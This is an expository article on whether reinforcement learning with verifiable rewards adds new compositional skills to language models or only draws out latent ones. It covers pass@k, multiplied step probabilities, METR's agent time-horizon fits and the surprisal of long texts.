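# Combinatorial explosion and whether deep compositions of known skills are latent in or absent from a language model

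## Background: sampling, reinforcement learning and the argument from multiplied probabilities

Combinatorial explosion is the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as the number of parts increases. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are ten billion possible texts of two pieces and 10^50 possible texts of ten. A language model writes text one piece at a time, and the correct solutions to a task with many steps may be a tiny share of everything it could write. A model can therefore be fairly good at every step and still almost never produce the whole solution.

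Further training sometimes makes such solutions common, and researchers disagree about how to describe the change. Some say the solution was latent in the model, meaning that it was already there in some sense but rarely or never appeared, while others say it was absent and training added it.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a text as input and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the result. This repeats until the program draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. The starting text is called the prompt, and the tokens added to it are the output. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can give different outputs.

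Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has its own vocabulary for this loop. As *DéjàQ* (2026) sets it out, each token is an action, and taking the action means adding the token to the text so far. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the available actions in every situation, so a language model is a policy. For a prompt x it defines a probability π(y | x) for every possible output y, which is the product of the probabilities of the tokens:

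π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

This product is exact for any model, because each factor is conditioned on the earlier tokens. Multiplying success rates over the steps of a task looks similar but needs a further assumption.

Strictly speaking, the policy is determined by both the model and its sampling settings. The most important setting is the temperature. A low temperature makes the most probable tokens even more likely to be chosen, and at temperature zero the program always chooses the top one. Another common setting, top-p sampling, discards the least probable tokens before each draw.

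### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Models acquire most of their skills in pretraining, where they learn to predict the next token in very large collections of text. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The form discussed here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), named in *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training methods for open language models. RLVR uses a program to check the model's outputs, whereas earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly used a second, learned model to score them. For a school mathematics problem, the program extracts the final number from the output and compares it with the known answer.

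A round of training begins with a batch of prompts. The current model writes several outputs for each, and the checker gives a reward of 1 to every correct output and 0 to the rest. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that the correct outputs become more probable and the incorrect ones less probable, and the next round samples from the adjusted model. Many set-ups also penalise the model for moving far from where it started. Training then maximises

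E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward, E is the average over sampled outputs, KL measures how far the current policy π has moved from a reference policy π_ref, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

This scheme uses an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. An output with nine good steps and one bad one gets the same zero as nonsense, and the reward doesn't indicate which step went wrong. "Base model" will mean the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion, even if it has had other training after pretraining.

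### Primitives, compositions and a running example

A small example helps to fix the terms. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, built a set of 25 simple operations on strings of characters and asked a model to predict the result of applying them. One of their problems starts from the string "htoek" and chains three operations:

1. Remove the vowels: "htoek" becomes "htk".
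2. Double every letter: "htk" becomes "hhttkk".
3. Alternate lower and upper case, starting with lower: "hhttkk" becomes "hHtTkK".

Each operation is a primitive, a step that the task treats as indivisible. The task could divide steps differently, for example by splitting "double every letter" into one step per letter. The chain is a composition, in which each primitive works on the result of the previous one. Its depth is the number of primitives, here three. Order matters, since a model that alternates the case before doubling the letters ends up with "hhTTkk".

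Yuan and colleagues gave the operations meaningless names such as "func_16" and first taught the model what each one does. The later problems showed only the names. The model therefore had to recall each operation as well as carry it out, and it could not have seen these problems in pretraining.

### Success probability and pass@k

The success probability p of a problem is the chance that one sampled output solves it. It is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs that the checker accepts. There can be very many such outputs, because a model can word the explanation that leads to "hHtTkK" in many different ways.

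A user who may draw several outputs has a better chance than p. The standard measure for this case is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled outputs solves. For a single problem the expected value follows in three steps, which Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, also set out. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So at least one succeeds with probability

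pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that p is the same for each. Both assumptions hold when a program draws k outputs from an unchanged model with the same prompt and settings. They fail if a later attempt has an earlier one in its context, or if training changes the model between attempts.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give three programming problems with very different success rates. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, had a success probability of 0.9 at adding one to every element of a list, 0.17 at summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 at undoing a cipher that rotates letters in groups of three. By the formula, 100 attempts make success practically certain on the first two problems and give about a 39% chance on the third. A thousand attempts raise the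 chance on the third to 99%. Over the whole set of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

For a set of problems, pass@k is the average of the single-problem values, so it can't be calculated by putting the average p into the formula. Suppose a model always solves one of two problems and never solves the other. The average p is 0.5, for which the formula gives 99.9% at ten attempts, but the true figure is 50% for any number of attempts. The value of p is also not known exactly. Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 outputs per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The result is the share of all possible selections of k outputs that contain at least one correct output. This estimate is right on average, whereas putting the observed rate c/n into the simpler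 formula gives a biased one.

The best sampling temperature depends on the number of attempts. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, since many attempts help more when they differ.

### The dispute

Some researchers hold that reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviour more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, take this view of current RLVR because base models catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts. A theoretical argument also supports this view. The model learns only from outputs that it samples itself, so a problem it never solves gives training no correct output to reinforce. Others, including Yuan and colleagues, hold that reinforcement learning adds new skills. Yuan and colleagues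 report that it taught their model compositions it had hardly ever got right before. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, agree, basing their position on a probabilistic definition of capability. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, thinks the general question has no answer. In Qu's view, the effect of training depends on whether the base model can carry out each primitive when it doesn't have to combine them itself, and whether complete solutions turn up within a feasible number of samples.

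### The argument for a new capability

Wang and colleagues give the fullest statement of the case that training adds something. In numbered form it runs:

1. Success probabilities multiply along a chain, so the success probability of a composition is the product of those of its steps.
2. For long chains the product falls below what any feasible amount of sampling would find.
3. What no feasible amount of sampling finds is not something the model can do.
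4. So training that makes such a solution common has added a capability.

In their illustration, a model gets each of five steps right with probability 0.3, so the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If RLVR raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the chain succeeds with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. Making each step a little more than twice as reliable therefore makes the chain about seventy times as likely to succeed.

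Premise 1 assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently of each other. Some early evidence fits this assumption. Chen and colleagues asked Codex to write programs that chain simple string operations from a set of 13, and each added operation cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. They remarked that a human programmer who can implement a chain of two should be able to implement one of any length.

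Premise 2 is a matter of arithmetic once premise 1 is in place, but the numbers have to be extreme enough. Wang and colleagues describe a chain with a success probability of 0.0024 as one that yields no success in 128 samples. By the formula for pass@k, 128 samples have about a 27% chance of containing at least one success, and 1,000 samples about a 91% chance. Five steps at 0.3 are within reach of ordinary sampling. Deeper chains at the same reliability soon leave it, as these values of the product show:

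| Success probability per step | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.0008 |
| 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.0024 | 0.000006 | 0.00000000003 |

The argument therefore depends heavily on what counts as having a primitive. If each step succeeds with probability 0.3, a chain's success rate drops below one in a million at 12 steps. At 0.9 per step this takes 132 steps, and at 0.99 it takes 1,375. A model that fails at a step seven times in ten has arguably not mastered it. If so, the argument describes a model with unreliable primitives more than one that only lacks their composition.

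Premise 3 differs from the others because no experiment alone could establish it. Wang and colleagues adopt it as a definition, calling a model that fails despite exhaustive sampling "fundamentally devoid of the corresponding capability". They accept that RLVR may give the model no new knowledge, but say the new capability lies in combining the old skills reliably.

### The rival argument

The case for latency starts from the same facts about the model:

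1. The base model can carry out every primitive in the chain.
2. It gives the complete solution a probability above zero.
3. What a model has all the parts of, and gives a probability above zero, is already in it.
4. So training that makes the solution common has only brought it out.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can already do, whether through better prompts, more samples or light training.

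Premise 2 is nearly always true because the final calculation in a language model usually gives every token a probability above zero, and a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive. Top-p sampling can make the premise false by setting the probability of discarded tokens to exactly zero, but that depends on the sampling settings. The premise is equally true of useless models. Yuan and colleagues note that any reasonable model would in theory solve everything given unlimited attempts, and Yue and colleagues note that even a uniform choice among all tokens would hit on the correct reasoning at an astronomically large k. A program that types six random letters, upper or lower case, produces "hHtTkK" about once in 20 billion tries. That is better than the rate in the table for a chain of twenty steps that each succeed with probability 0.3, even though the program has no ability to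 remove vowels.

Yue and colleagues point to correct outputs that base models produce within 128 or 1,024 samples, which is a feasible number, so their argument does not depend on probabilities of that size. For the problems they tested, they deny premise 2 of the first argument and do not need to dispute its premise 3. If no feasible amount of sampling would find a solution, a positive probability is not enough to call it latent, and the only other available reason is that the model has the parts.

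How well skill at single operations predicts success on a composition depends on what else the composition requires. On the problem with "htoek", one of the models that Yuan and colleagues tested before any reinforcement learning answered "hToEk". It had applied the case change correctly to the original string and ignored the other two operations. A model that habitually stops after one operation would fail at depth two even if it performed each operation perfectly, whereas multiplying its success probabilities would predict that it solves chains of any depth.

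## When success probabilities multiply along a chain of steps, and when they do not

The first premise of the argument for a new capability treats the success probability of a composition as the product of those of its steps. One version of this is true of every chain. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the events that steps 1 to n come out right. The chain rule of probability then gives

P(S₁ and … and Sₙ) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

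where P(S₂ | S₁) is the probability that step 2 comes out right given that step 1 did. Like the product over tokens, the equation holds for any model. It predicts very little, however, because the direct way to measure the later factors is to run the whole chain and look at the runs in which the earlier steps went right.

If success at earlier steps does not affect success at later ones, each conditional factor in the equation equals that step's own success probability. We can then measure the steps separately and predict how often the whole chain will succeed. When every step has the same probability p, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. This is how Wang and colleagues get 0.0024 for five steps at 0.3. Long chains often fail even when each step is very reliable. A hundred steps at 0.99 all succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

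If the steps are not independent, their success rates only set limits on how often the chain succeeds. A chain cannot succeed more often than its least reliable step, and its failure probability cannot exceed the sum of its steps' failure probabilities. For five steps that each succeed with probability 0.3, the chain's success probability can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. A model would reach 0.3 if it got every step right on the problems it understood and every step wrong on the rest. It would stay at 0 if it always left out at least one operation, as the model that answered "hToEk" did on its problem. The figure of 0.0024 therefore depends at least as much on the assumption of independence as on the step rates.

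The formula pⁿ also assumes that only one sequence of steps leads to the answer, that p is the same for every problem, and that one wrong step makes the final answer wrong.

### Carrying out steps and choosing them

In the string problems of Yuan and colleagues, the prompt names the operations in order and the model only has to carry them out. A harder version would give the starting string "htoek" and the target "hHtTkK" and leave the model to find the operations. With 25 operations, there are 25³ = 15,625 sequences of three. A model that chose among them at random would pick a particular sequence with probability 0.000064, even if it carried out every operation perfectly.

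If each of n steps has one right option out of b, random choices are all right with probability 1/bⁿ. If each chosen step is also executed correctly with independent probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability (p/b)ⁿ. Both pⁿ and 1/bⁿ shrink exponentially, but 1/bⁿ usually shrinks much faster. Over twenty steps, 99% reliable execution succeeds throughout 82% of the time, while guessing between two options at each step is right throughout about once in a million tries.

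Practice on single operations raises p, the probability of executing a step correctly, but doesn't reduce b, the number of options at each step. Some knowledge of which step should come next can help the model pick the right one with a probability q well above 1/b. At q = 0.9 and p = 0.99, a chain of twenty steps succeeds about 10% of the time.

Counting possible sequences exaggerates a problem's difficulty when more than one of them works. Asadulaev, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Reinforcement Learning*, write the success probability as a sum over all successful paths, where each path contributes the product of its step probabilities. A problem with one successful path of probability 0.5 is as easy as one with two successful paths of probability 0.25 each. If a solution needs five different operations once each, in any order, 120 of the 3,125 possible five-step sequences are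 correct. Choosing operations at random succeeds 3.8% of the time, compared with 0.03% if only one order works.

Having more routes to a solution does not necessarily stop the exponential decay. If c of the b options at every step can still lead to a solution, random choice over n steps succeeds with probability (c/b)ⁿ, which still shrinks exponentially unless nearly every option is acceptable. Asadulaev and colleagues estimate that a solution made of d fragments, each with probability ρ, takes about ρ⁻ᵈ samples to appear complete. Five fragments that each have a one-in-ten chance of appearing in an attempt would need about 100,000 attempts to appear together.

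### The Algebrarium experiment

Wang and colleagues tested whether execution errors multiply when the prompt specifies the operations. They wrote a program, Algebrarium, that generates problems from invented algebraic systems, so that the problems could not have appeared in a model's pretraining data. Each system has a set of elements and a rule for combining two of them into a third.

| System | Elements | Rule for combining two elements | Does order matter? |
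|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted History | A direction and a distance, written in base 7 with letters for digits | Add them as signed numbers | No |
| Enigma | Three letters | Add letter by letter, returning to A after Z | No |
| Knitting | Strings of two moves and their inverses | Join the strings and cancel neighbouring inverses | Yes |
| Rubik's Cube | Rearrangements | Carry out one after the other | Yes |

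A problem in Encrypted History might ask for FWD(ad) + BACK(ef). The letters "ad" stand for 3 and "ef" for 33, so the sum is −30, which the system writes as BACK(ec). One such combination is a primitive, and a longer expression chains several.

Wang and colleagues used RLVR to train six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families only on single-operation problems, 3,200 from each system. They then tested the models on 800 problems with two to five operations and estimated the success probability on each problem from 128 outputs. They also scored the models on each operation in a problem separately, giving them the correct intermediate result as input. If the steps succeed independently, the probability of solving the whole problem is the product of these separate scores.

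Accuracy fell roughly as pⁿ, where n is the number of operations. Across problems, the correlation between the predicted product and the actual success rate was between 0.69 and 0.96. Wang and colleagues also looked at problems that a base model had failed in all 128 samples, though its success probability on them could still be a percent or two. After training, 22.6% of these problems had a success rate of at least 0.125, and the average rate within that 22.6% was about 0.60.

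The experiment is good evidence that practice on single operations can make longer compositions common. The models never trained on a composition, so their gain on longer problems cannot come from rewarded examples of compositions. The experiment is weaker evidence that the steps succeed independently. The correlation between measured success rates and predicted products would be just as high if every rate were half its predicted product. Both quantities also fall as problems get longer, so a test set of mixed depths produces some correlation whether or not the steps are independent. The results for the untrained Llama and Gemma models add little evidence because they cluster near zero on both measures. In other experiments, models succeeded on whole tasks far less often than their scores on isolated steps predicted.

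More than three quarters of the previously unsolved problems stayed below the 0.125 threshold. Training also made models worse at some single operations, mostly ones that the Llama and Gemma models had already done well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards the average over all problems and does not protect any particular skill.

### Problems of unequal difficulty

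Suppose every step succeeds in half of a set of problems and every step fails in the other half. The average step succeeds half the time, so multiplying gives a success rate of 0.5¹⁰, about 0.1%, at depth ten. The actual rate is 50% at every depth.

Milder differences have the same effect. Suppose half the problems have a success rate of 0.99 per step and the other half 0.5, with independent steps within each problem. The average step rate is 0.745, and 0.745¹⁰ is about 0.05. The actual average success rate over ten steps is 0.45, because the model still solves about 90% of the easy half. For any mixture of problems with step rates p and n steps each, the average of pⁿ is never smaller than the average p raised to the power n.

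In this example, the average success rate rises from step to step even though the model does not change during a run. The first step succeeds 74.5% of the time. Among the runs that reach them, the second step succeeds 83% of the time and the tenth succeeds 99% of the time. The rate rises because runs on hard problems tend to fail early, so the later averages mostly describe easy problems. Someone who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that the model becomes more reliable as it goes along.

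Unequal difficulty therefore does not improve the chance of solving any particular hard problem. In the hard half, all ten steps still succeed in only about one run in a thousand. The average success rate can decline slowly even when the success rate on every single problem decays exponentially, and this slow decline does not make deep compositions of difficult steps any more likely to succeed.

### Repairing errors

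A model that writes out its reasoning can correct it, and an agent (a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools) can test its own work. If the model gets each step right at first with probability p and repairs a share r of its errors, each step ends up right with probability p + (1 − p)r. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.8, this probability is 0.98, and the success rate of a twenty-step chain rises from 12% to 67%. The success rate still falls exponentially with the number of steps as long as r stays fixed below 1, but much more slowly.

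A reliable check after every step makes a larger difference. If the five steps again each succeed with probability 0.3, and the model can repeat each step until it passes, it needs 3.3 attempts per step on average, or about 17 in all. If it can check only the final answer, it needs about 410 complete chains on average. The expected work grows exponentially with depth when only the final answer is checked, but checking every step makes it grow in proportion to depth.

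Experiments that vary the length of a task find both regular and irregular decay in success. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that, across 10,664 runs, success fell steadily with length on every task that was not trivial for the model. It fell most steeply on a cipher task, where one early misapplied edit spoils everything after it. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model, as one would expect if an error ruins the result on some tasks but not on others.

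*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares the success rates of ten models over 23,392 runs with the prediction pⁿ. Average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long ones. The paper puts long tasks at about four times the length of short ones, so pⁿ gives 0.763⁴, or about 34%, for an average model. The measured average fell more slowly than that, and it did not fall between long and very long tasks. Averaging over ten unequal models accounts for part of the difference. One of the models, Qwen3 30B, did worse than predicted, solving 22.2% of the long tasks instead of 33.0%.

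The paper attributes the faster declines to positive correlation between errors at different steps. This is doubtful because positive correlation normally makes complete success more likely for given step success rates. Harder steps are a simpler explanation. DeepSeek V3 failed early in 2% of its runs on short tasks and in 11% on very long ones, so the long tasks seem to have been harder from the beginning. If so, no single p could describe both short and long tasks.

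### Long agent tasks and a constant failure rate

METR, a non-profit research organisation in California, has collected much of the data on how agents perform on longer tasks. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is based on the estimated time a skilled human needs for each task, not the time the agent takes. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its predicted success rate is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter human time at which that rate is 80%.

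The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that a very simple rule explains the data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, however far it has already come. This is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps. The success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, and it works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent that has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

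Under this rule, the 50% horizon should always be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, because setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322h. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original paper, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a ratio of about 4. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise in the data. Across models, METR found that the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon.

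Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured in December 2025 on its original set of tasks, departed much further from a constant failure rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11. With a constant failure rate and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes, and the success rate on 27-minute tasks would have been 94%.

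### What METR's fitting method contributes

METR does not observe either horizon directly. For each model it fits a curve of the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls with length. The ratio of the two horizons is 4^(1/β), so it depends on β alone. Opus 4.5's ratio corresponds to a β of about 0.58, and a ratio of 3.1 to about 1.22. Anything that makes the fitted curve too flat lengthens the 50% horizon of a strong model, shortens its 80% horizon, or does both.

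In a March research note, METR (2026) describes several causes of such flattening. One is that the curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A success rate of 90% where the curve predicts 99.9% incurs a heavy penalty in the fit, which flattens the whole curve. METR illustrated this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

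Until March 2026 the fit also contained a penalty on steep slopes, which METR has since removed as a mistake. The published figures for Opus 4.5 date from before the correction. Errors in the estimated human times flatten the curve as well, because some tasks end up on the wrong part of the scale. METR tried to correct for these errors by adding more noise to the data, measuring its effect and extrapolating backwards. It considers the result very uncertain. For Opus 4.6 the various fits give these ratios:

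| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slope for each model | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 |
| Separate slope, corrected for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6.0 |
| One slope for all models, corrected for noisy task lengths | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 5.2 |

The version with one slope for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. So much of the difference in slope between models is probably noise, and the ratio of 11 for Opus 4.5 should not count as a special property of that model. A shared ratio of about 5 is still larger than a constant failure rate allows.

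The number of long tasks is also small. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and that this gap lowered its 50% horizon to 59 minutes. The original set had 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The enlarged set has 31, but METR (2026) says in its January announcement that it measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

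### Whether agents become more reliable as a task goes on

A ratio above 3.1 could mean that agents fail less often per minute once they are well into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that allows for this, the Weibull curve S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ), in which λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1, falls over time if κ is lower and rises if κ is higher. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. The lower value for humans may mean that they are better at correcting their errors. The Weibull curve fitted about as well as METR's, and each fitted better on seven models.

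This analysis persuaded Ord, who in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) dropped the constant failure rate and accepted that agents' failure rates fall during a task. Opus 4.5 still puzzled him. Its ratio of 11 between the horizons would need a κ of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to those for other models, and a κ of 0.6 gives a ratio of only about 6.6. Ord suspected noise, and METR's later note on its fitting method supports this. He also warned that estimates at high reliability depend heavily on the choice of curve. The Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and it isn't possible to tell from the data which curve is right.

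Ord had already raised a different explanation in a footnote to his first paper. Every task could have its own constant failure rate, with some tasks harder per minute than others. The average success rate would then flatten as it did in the example with step rates of 0.99 and 0.5. If failure rates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, the average success rate at length t is exactly 1/(1 + t/h). This is METR's curve with β = 1, and it gives a ratio of 4 even though no agent becomes more reliable during any task.

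Tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solves about a third of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, never solves another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If each of these tasks had a 50% success rate, six runs would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of them.

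Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. In their statistical model, which predicts held-out results better than METR's, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily outside that range. A constant failure rate would instead imply that an agent that solves half of all 30-minute tasks solves 93% of 3-minute tasks.

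Analysts disagree about how much these differences distort the 80% horizon. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss modelled the variation explicitly and estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for a task drawn at random. In the comments, people who work with METR replied that METR's curve already reflects the variation because it is fitted to all tasks of each length. One of them had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's result came from including tasks whose human times were only estimates.

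*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curve cannot show whether failure rates fall during a task. Whenever β is 1 or less (a ratio of 4 or more), a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates produces exactly the same curve. So do suitable mixtures of tasks with rising rates. The Opus 4.5 figures are therefore compatible with pⁿ on every task.

Repeated runs of the same task help show whether the failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, a model succeeds on both of two runs exactly as often as it succeeds on one run of a task twice as long. This remains true after averaging over tasks, provided that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. If failure rates fall during a task, the single task must be more than twice as long to match the success rate of the two runs, and if they rise, less than twice as long. Zhao applied this test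 to METR's public data and found no model for which the ratio of lengths was reliably above two. For the five strongest models in the original data, the ratio was reliably below two, which would mean rising failure rates. In the newer data, this held for three of the five strong models that allowed the same comparison. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, it held for none of ten models.

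Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and writing. Its conclusions depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, including that repeated runs of a task are independent. A factor below two could also arise because a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs for it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to run the same task many times at each of several lengths, but METR's data include each task at only one length.

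## Why the probability of one text says little about the probability of a behaviour

Premise 2 of the argument for a new capability concerns the success probability of a composition, which is hard to measure when it is small. The probability of one written-out solution is much easier to get, because it is the product of the probabilities the model returns for each token. But the two probabilities can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and they can move in opposite directions during training.

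### Ordinary output is improbable too

The probabilities of long texts are easier to handle as logarithms. The surprise of a text, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over its probability. A text with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Because token probabilities multiply, the surprises of the tokens add up to the surprise of the text.

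Suppose a model's output has an average surprisal of half a bit per token, as it would if every token had a probability of about 0.71. A 1,000-token text with that average has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. The model will practically never write the same text twice, but everything it normally writes at that length is about as improbable. The real average varies with the model, the subject and the temperature, but any value well above zero leads to the same result.

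The average surprise of a random draw is called entropy. If the model gives each possible next token v the probability p(v), the entropy of that draw is

H = Σ p(v) × log₂(1/p(v))

The entropy of a draw is 0 when one token is certain and 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved that the surprise per token of a long output is almost certain to be close to the average entropy of the draws that produced it, even though each draw depends on all the earlier ones. The texts whose surprise per token is close to this average form the typical set. If the average entropy is about H along all of them, there are roughly 2^(nH) typical texts of n tokens, each with a probability of about 2^(−nH), and together they have nearly all of the probability.

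A toy model in the same paper has two tokens and repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits per token. A typical output of 1,000 tokens switches about 100 times and has a surprise of about 469 bits. The most probable output never switches and has a surprise of 152 bits. It is 2³¹⁷ times as probable as any one typical text, but it will practically never appear, because there are about 2⁴⁶⁹ typical texts.

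Mudireddy and colleagues checked the theorem on two open models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The surprise of each model's own texts stayed within two standard deviations of the predicted value. For Llama, a magazine article and a text by another model were far more surprising than the theorem predicts for Llama's own output. An excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* was less surprising than predicted, because Llama had memorised it and gave each next token a probability of about 99%. Even so, Llama would reproduce 1,000 tokens without an error only about once in 23,000 attempts.

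A solution's surprise therefore means little until we compare it with the surprise of ordinary output of the same length. At half a bit per token, a solution of 2,000 tokens is 2⁵⁰⁰ times less probable than one of 1,000 tokens, even if it is no harder to find. Many researchers divide by length and report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the surprise per token. This removes the effect of length but can hide important differences. Thirty extra bits make a 1,000-token text a billion times less probable than ordinary output of that length, but raise its average surprise only from 0.50 to 0.53 bits per token.

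Yue and colleagues used perplexity to argue that base models already contain the reasoning of their trained versions. They had a trained model write 16 outputs for each of two problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students. Under the base model, these outputs had perplexities similar to the lower ones among the base model's own outputs. They concluded that the base model was highly likely to generate such responses, but this does not follow from the perplexities alone. In the toy model, every output with 50 switches or fewer has low perplexity, yet such outputs turn up less than once in 100 million draws. The correct outputs that Yue and colleagues found by sampling the base model are much better evidence.

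### Adding up the texts that count

A behaviour is a set B of outputs that count as doing the same thing. Its probability for a prompt x is the sum

P(B | x) = Σ π(y | x), taken over all outputs y in B

The success probability p is this sum when B contains every output that the checker accepts. A reference solution is one term in the sum, so its probability is a lower bound on p, but often one far too low to be useful. Suppose an explanation of how "htoek" becomes "hHtTkK" has ten places where either of two phrasings is correct and equally likely. The explanation then has 1,024 versions, each with 1/1,024 of their combined probability. Ten more such places would make each version about a thousand times less likely without changing how often the model solves the problem.

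If N texts count as the behaviour and each has a surprise of about s bits, the behaviour's probability is about N × 2⁻ˢ. Three examples show how much this probability depends on N.

The first is an ordinary essay of 1,000 tokens, again at half a bit per token. The second is a password the model has never seen. Someone fixed it in advance by drawing 16 characters at random from the 94 printable ones on a keyboard. The third is a correct proof of 1,000 tokens. Its wording is ordinary, but it depends on an idea that comes up in one attempt in a million, which adds 20 bits.

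| Output | Surprise of one text | Texts that count | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary essay | 500 bits | About 2⁵⁰⁰ | Close to 1 |
| Password chosen in advance | 105 bits | 1 | 2⁻¹⁰⁵ |
| Rare correct proof | 520 bits | About 2⁵⁰⁰ | 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million |

The password is by far the hardest of the three to get, even though its text is the least surprising. Comparing it with ordinary output of the same kind doesn't show this difficulty either, because every other string of 16 random characters is just as surprising. The comparison does work for the proof, because its 20 extra bits of surprise match the rarity of the idea. They are also its bits of selection, the base-2 logarithm of one over the behaviour's probability.

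Both factual premises of the argument that compositions are latent also hold for the password, because the model can type every character and gives the string a positive probability. But nothing in the model distinguishes this password from the other 2¹⁰⁵ or so possible passwords. If the proof is latent in a more interesting sense, that must be because of something the password lacks, such as a tendency in the model to take steps that suit the problem.

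### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The probability of a single reference solution understates the probability that a model solves a problem, because it leaves out other valid solutions. If a checker looks only at the final answer, however, the measured probability can be too high, because it includes texts that reach the right answer without valid reasoning. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right once in a thousand times, and a thousand blind guesses have a 63% chance of including the right answer. A model that guesses plausible numbers will do better. A measured success probability of 0.001 on such a problem is therefore compatible with the model producing no valid solutions at all.

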